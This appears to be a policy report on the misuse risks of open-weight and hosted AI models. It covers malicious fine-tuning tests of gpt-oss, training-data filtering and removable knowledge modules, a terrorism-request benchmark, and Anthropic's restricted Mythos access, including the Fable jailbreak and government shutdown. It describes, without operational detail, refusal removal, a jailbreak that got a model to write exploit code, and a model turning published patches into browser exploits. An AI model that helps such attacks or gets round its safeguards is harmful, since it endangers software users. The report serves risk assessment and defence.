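Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published before sending them to Firefox users. The model used the fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who visited a malicious web page. Building an attack from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but software makers can still lose part of their preparation time when updates are slow.

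Greater capability does not necessarily bring a matching increase in harm, since an attacker still has to, for example, get a victim to visit a malicious page. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold with little public evidence that much had changed. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it.

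### What only hosted models could do in December 2026

The best hosted models were still ahead on AISI's hardest simulated network, "Zero Energy". AISI planted no route into it, and security reviewers knew of no way to break in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed in all 12 of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Faisal.

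This lead is unlikely to last long. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain, in 2027, the abilities of the best hosted models of December 2026.

Only the most advanced hacking ability is therefore concentrated in hosted models, and open-weight models have recently matched each advance after about four to seven months. An attacker could already use a downloaded model against a target like Doing Life, but breaking into a network like Zero Energy requires getting access to a hosted model or waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

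## Testing and safeguarding a model before its weights are published

Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so they have to look for dangers and build in safeguards before they publish it. OpenAI ran unusually thorough tests before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and found that even a version trained for harm would add little to what other open models could already do. That comparison was a reasonable argument for one release, but it would be a poor rule for a long series of them, because each new model raises the level against which developers judge the next. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard so far, but the best evidence for it comes from small models and from biology.

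### The worst version an adversary could make

Developers of open-weight models have often tested how reliably the released version refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that a determined attacker may first remove the refusals or train the model to get better at a harmful task. OpenAI therefore made and tested harmful versions of gpt-oss, which it kept private. It calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

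A test's result depends on the adversary the tester assumes. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled team that had good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, so its results should be close to the most that such a team could achieve.

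OpenAI worked with the larger of its two models, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. It reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without making the model less capable, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

OpenAI asked whether either version would reach "High" capability under its safety rules. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats that they could not have created otherwise. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

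### The biology tests

OpenAI gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and faulty laboratory instructions. The table combines results from the research paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Experts' score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | The modified gpt-oss did better than the experts; the released version scored about zero because it refused |
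| Virology problems from laboratory work | 40% on average | All models scored higher |
| Practical knowledge that is obscure to outsiders | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models fell between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | All models scored lower |

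The modified model therefore contained extensive knowledge but was worse than experts at diagnosing failed experiments. These tests are proxies for steps a weapon-maker would have to take. Nobody tested whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had already judged to be below High. In the research paper, which used a near-final version of gpt-oss, the modified model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card's results for the final release, o3 was ahead on practical knowledge too. But OpenAI had a more worrying hosted product than o3, ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

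The existing open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all Chinese. On most tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. The exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss clearly beat all three even before OpenAI modified it. This matters because a model gives more uplift when it supplies answers that people can't find online.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

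OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get out of them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. OpenAI also admits it may have underestimated gpt-oss, because it used limited training data and simple tools.

### The hacking tests

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges it had not seen. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without help.

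The extra training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system the failed ones might well reveal the attack.

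OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are now a poor guide to open models in general. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from further training alone, so such training can add much more than OpenAI found.

### The argument for release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither modified version had reached the High threshold. The company also judged the marginal risk to be small, although it accepted that gpt-oss might add some new biological capability. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

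The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is the stronger reason for publishing it, because that finding does not depend on what other companies have released. If the modified model had been able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the existence of a similar open model would have been a much weaker reason to publish gpt-oss.

Outsiders had some influence on the tests. SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the method. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent. One result was a new test on laboratory protocols that the model could not have seen in training.

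Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. The reviewers could improve the tests, but OpenAI set the standard and decided whether its own model met it.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. According to OpenAI, those two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss was no longer a significant step forward in biology. A few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger step, although the absolute risk of publishing it would have been no higher.

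Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, other developers could use it as their own baseline. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target. They report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI warns in its paper that small advances can add up over a series of releases, and recommends that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. It expected that even small open models could eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

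A new model might exceed a fixed limit on absolute risk and still add little to what attackers can already download, so the absolute and marginal tests would give different results. Withholding that model would do limited good. The most important decision is therefore whether to publish the first open model that crosses the limit. Marginal risk is also easiest to see for that first model, because no equivalent is available for download.

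### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal harmful information it has learned. Developers can also filter the training data to keep the model from learning that information, so that an attacker who removes the refusals has less to recover.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also used only about half as much data from several biology collections. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without this reduction, and found no sign that the reduction had made gpt-oss worse at biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that success may depend on how developers filter. The comparison was also loose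 because it involved two different models, and halving the biology text may still leave a model with plenty to learn from.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data and the others on filtered versions.

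The filter first checked documents against a list of words common in papers on dangerous biology and passed any with fewer than two of them. The stricter version removed all the rest, between 8 and 9 percent of the documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model.

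The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46 percent of the original questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge did not measurably drop.

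The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of text on dangerous biology over 10,000 steps. Filtering proved substantially resistant to this, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Unlike filtering, some of those safeguards also stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which means that a harmless user could remove them by accident.

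O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that much can usually do more. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This barrier would work better against a lone novice than against a state weapons programme, which already employs experts.

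Anthropic found a smaller benefit when it removed weapons-related material from its own training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, while preserving its useful abilities.

### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when shown the relevant summary with each question. This is a practical weakness because many people connect models to search engines. A model used this way adds less, since the user could have searched without it, but it could still explain and combine what it finds.

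Another technique, circuit breaking, is applied after training and disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It made the models worse at using dangerous text they were shown, and it worked well alongside filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

Filtering also works better on specialised knowledge than on general behaviour. A model needs precise facts to give advice on a dangerous virus, and these facts come from a small share of its training data. It doesn't need such facts to insult people or agree to a harmful request. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards.

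Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology because the knowledge a model needs to attack a program overlaps heavily with what it needs to write, test and repair one. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking skills as an open question. A company that sells a coding model also has little reason to remove much of the overlapping material. Filtering is therefore less promising against hacking, the kind of attack in which open models have advanced most visibly.

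The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, worked only with text and performed worse than other open models of their size. A much larger model might be better at working out the missing knowledge from harmless science. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether such a model would help someone in a laboratory.

### Dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering has a commercial drawback because it also takes the knowledge away from legitimate researchers. A developer that wanted to serve a vaccine laboratory and also publish a safer version would have to train two models. In July 2026, researchers at the technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, described a way to produce both versions from one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

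For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. Training on general text updates the model's main weights as usual. Training on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the main weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Each layer's output is the sum of the main part and whichever modules are switched on, so the developer can remove a subject by deleting its module.

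The researchers measured each model's knowledge of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model does at the end of its training, and 0.5 means as well as the ordinary model did halfway through. In a small test with children's stories, GRAM and filtering both scored 0.99 on a topic the researchers kept. On a topic they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The scores on the removed topic are well above zero because a model that has learned English can predict much of a story on any topic.

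A larger test, on models with 800 million parameters, covered four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject. Each of the four modules could be switched on or off, so one model could take 16 forms.

GRAM did better than filtering when some of the data was unlabelled. The researchers hid half of the labels, so the filter let unlabelled virology papers through as general text. The average score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was then 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Developers can't label trillions of words perfectly, so GRAM's tolerance of missing labels may be its most useful property.

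A developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights and offer the complete model only to vetted users on its own servers. An attacker would then have to reteach the published model what the deleted modules contained. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

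The test of whether an attacker could recover the removed knowledge was fairly weak. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge.

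The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at it than the smaller ones. A model's absolute ability matters more to an attacker than its gap from an ordinary model, so this result does not show that a published frontier model would be safe.

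Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predict text, and nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. As with filtering, some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

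### How models respond to terrorist requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, reported a pilot test of how readily models help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four hosted. Each test was a single message, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

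The testers made the same technical requests with a stated harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. Users can easily lie about their intent, so safeguards that depend on stated intent mostly stop people who are honest about their plans. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as avoiding detection and planning operations.

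Two of the open-weight models were uncensored versions, which the testers included as a worst case. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. They had little effect on the overall refusal rate. If each model received about the same number of requests, excluding these two would raise the rate from 57 percent to about 61 percent for the other 25.

Among models with their safeguards intact, whether a model was open-weight or hosted did not predict how safe it was. Anthropic's hosted Claude models and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, and the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind. The test included only four hosted models, so it is weak evidence about hosted models in general. But it shows that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse about as well as the best hosted ones.

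The comparison mainly concerns refusal training, the safeguard that both kinds of model share. A single message can't show whether a provider would notice a pattern of requests over several weeks and close the account, and Falcon3's refusals last only until somebody removes them. The pilot is therefore a good guide to what a casual user will encounter, but not to what a determined terrorist could obtain.

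A small model that agrees to every request may still give wrong instructions, so the testers separately checked the accuracy of answers about weapons. Nine of the 27 models gave at least some answers that were both accurate and detailed enough to act on.

### What open-weight developers do and propose

Developers' practices still vary widely. OpenAI tested harmful versions of gpt-oss, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after government testers reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

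The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 is the most detailed proposal from an open-weight developer. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A provider can tolerate a more capable model on its own servers because filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk. The developer of an open-weight model should judge it by what a well-resourced team could make it do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI's tests are based on the same principle.

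The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a limit on, for example, biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

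Under the framework, developers place a model in a zone by considering its capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. They make one overall judgement, with no separate test for each factor. This lets them account for context but makes the result hard for outsiders to check. Two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

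To account for successive releases, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review whether the total risk has grown enough to change the threshold. But their framework also recommends the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best hosted ones, and only light checks for models well below them. As hosted models improve, an open model with the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 will drop into the group that gets light checks, even though it will be just as capable of attacking a computer that nobody has updated. Fixed red lines would prevent this, as long as developers don't move them.

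A developer can have good reasons to raise a threshold. The same model can do less damage if software makers have fixed the flaws it can find, or if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders better. The framework allows for this by including society's ability to withstand harm. A developer that raises a threshold for this reason should be able to point to a specific improvement in defences, rather than to a competitor's release.

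Developers could also state more clearly what kind of attacker they assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they describe this attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified most of these for gpt-oss, but said little about how the attackers would be organised or how long they would keep trying.

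A single description of the attacker may not be enough for an open-weight model, because the person who modifies it may not be the person who uses it. OpenAI's biology tests partly allowed for this by giving the model expert training and then judging whether it would help a novice.

All of these measures are still voluntary, and the developer who decides on them usually benefits from the release. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, restrict the weights to verified users. Restricting access would delay the spread of a dangerous model, but only as long as no verified user leaked a copy.

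## Limiting who may use Claude Mythos and Fable

A developer that keeps its weights private can offer a model to a few chosen organisations and withdraw it later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model's successors without a licence, and Anthropic switched those models off worldwide within hours. Hosting made the quick shutdown possible, but the shutdown also cut off lawful users over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers only what they could get from weaker models.

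### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

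The partners use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them. They access it through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main test for choosing them was whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list. These matter because someone who stole a partner's login would get the model with few safeguards.

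Alongside Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI has a similar group of partners for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak.

Restricting access is meant to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. At least one model that capable, Kimi K3.1 Pro, arrived sooner.

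### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic could offer both because its classifiers are separate from the weights.

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, such as some routine security work, so a user who gets past them may reach only these harmless tasks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "narrow" if it unlocks one behaviour and "universal" if it unlocks a wide range of dangerous ones. Before launch, testers including the US government and the UK's AISI spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although some customers disliked the change.

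### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

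Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison 2026).

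The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon to work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow jailbreak that had exposed minor flaws, all already known.

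Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns about jailbreaks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. But Anthropic said the letter did not detail the concern, which makes the government's case hard for outsiders to judge.

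### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

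Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale like this could give governments a reason to respond differently to narrow jailbreaks than to universal ones.

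The government kept some influence over who gets new models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In July, CNBC's sources said that companies would need explicit government approval for the partners they chose (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied this and said companies made their own decisions. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

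### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received technology in the legal sense.

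Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

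Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks it matters what the government is controlling. A model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees and could exclude researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology, because the law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items. It is much less clear that the law covers all use of the model.

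Past practice favours Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

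Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a more detailed argument against treating access to Fable as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. Commerce might reply that a foreign company could copy much of the model's ability through distillation. But the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

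The risk of distillation is also a weak reason for a complete ban. Distillation takes very many requests, so limits on heavy use would address it with far less disruption. Similarly, a legal theory based on dangerous answers supports blocking those answers, but not cutting off a foreign user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

No court has ruled on whether Commerce had the power to impose the licence requirement. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Fable returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce ended the requirement but did not give up its claim to the power, so it could try to impose a similar requirement on any company with foreign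 users.

### What the shutdown cost

A government can't do to an open-weight model what Commerce did to Fable. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in July, no authority could have switched off every copy. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew Fable from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, corrected the fault and restored access.

But a shutdown also cuts off legitimate users when the company can't separate them from suspicious ones. Legion, which is based in San Jose, lost Fable under an order aimed at foreigners. It told the court that every day without the model put its survival at greater risk, according to TechSpot. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage. If the order had covered all of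 Anthropic's models, a company that relied only on Anthropic would have fared much worse.

Competitors used the shutdown in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

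Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the lost trust will be hard to repair. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. That period began long before the directive, so most of the growth probably had other causes, such as low prices and better models. Z.ai must also have built GLM-5.2 before it knew about the order. The shutdown gave open-weight developers a selling point, but these figures do not show how many customers switched because of it.

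In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls that earlier strict controls on night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged foreign alternatives. He also thinks that loose controls let sensitive technology reach hostile states, and he sees neither approach as clearly better. For AI misuse, the drawback of strict controls is that lawful customers who leave because of them turn to developers whose safeguards anyone can remove.

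### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The benefit of restricted access depends on what defenders do with their head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that partners found at least 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. For example, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

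By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It is hard to check how many of those the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix their own software, the flaws do not appear in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself.

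Progress on those projects has been slow. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals as well as the ledger of individual flaws, and the two do not match.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in Anthropic's scans | Fixes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75, counting only serious flaws |
| Late August | 26,153 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger |

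The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September but only 15 fixes. The 217 fixes in the ledger are about 0.6 percent of everything the scans had found.

That percentage makes the programme look worse than it is, because most of the findings were still unchecked. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 by the end of November. That is about one in eight of those it had reported, which is still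 low after almost eight months.

The main obstacle to fixing flaws is a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce and report each flaw, then write and test a fix, and many open-source projects rely on volunteers for maintenance. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Large companies fixing their own code moved faster. Palo Alto Networks, for example, included more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release.

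The quality of the reports is also disputed. Outside reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the findings they examined, but VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 findings were not vulnerabilities. A reviewer may confirm a real bug that the maintainers don't consider a security threat. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severe.

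In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that outsiders have to take too much on trust. Anthropic has a good reason to keep details of unfixed flaws private, but it could, without helping attackers, publish more about how many fixes its partners have made. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but this claim is weaker because Mozilla's results are evidence that Mythos is better than at least Opus 4.6.

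### Who gets access first

Anthropic's first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Some of the chosen companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

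There is a good argument for starting with large companies, because a fix to Windows or Chrome protects people who have never heard of Mythos, and a small group is easier to vet and monitor. However, hospitals also run old equipment and badly configured networks that no update from Microsoft will fix. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had given access to only about 200.

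In August, Anthropic began offering some of the benefits of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an attack. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way. Someone who stole a customer's account could still learn about flaws in that customer's code, but would not get a general hacking assistant. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software.

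On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the separate programmes with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. The wider system should help smaller defenders, but it also gives Anthropic many more accounts to vet and protect from theft. The head start was nearly over by then, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

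## What US and EU rules ask of open and closed models

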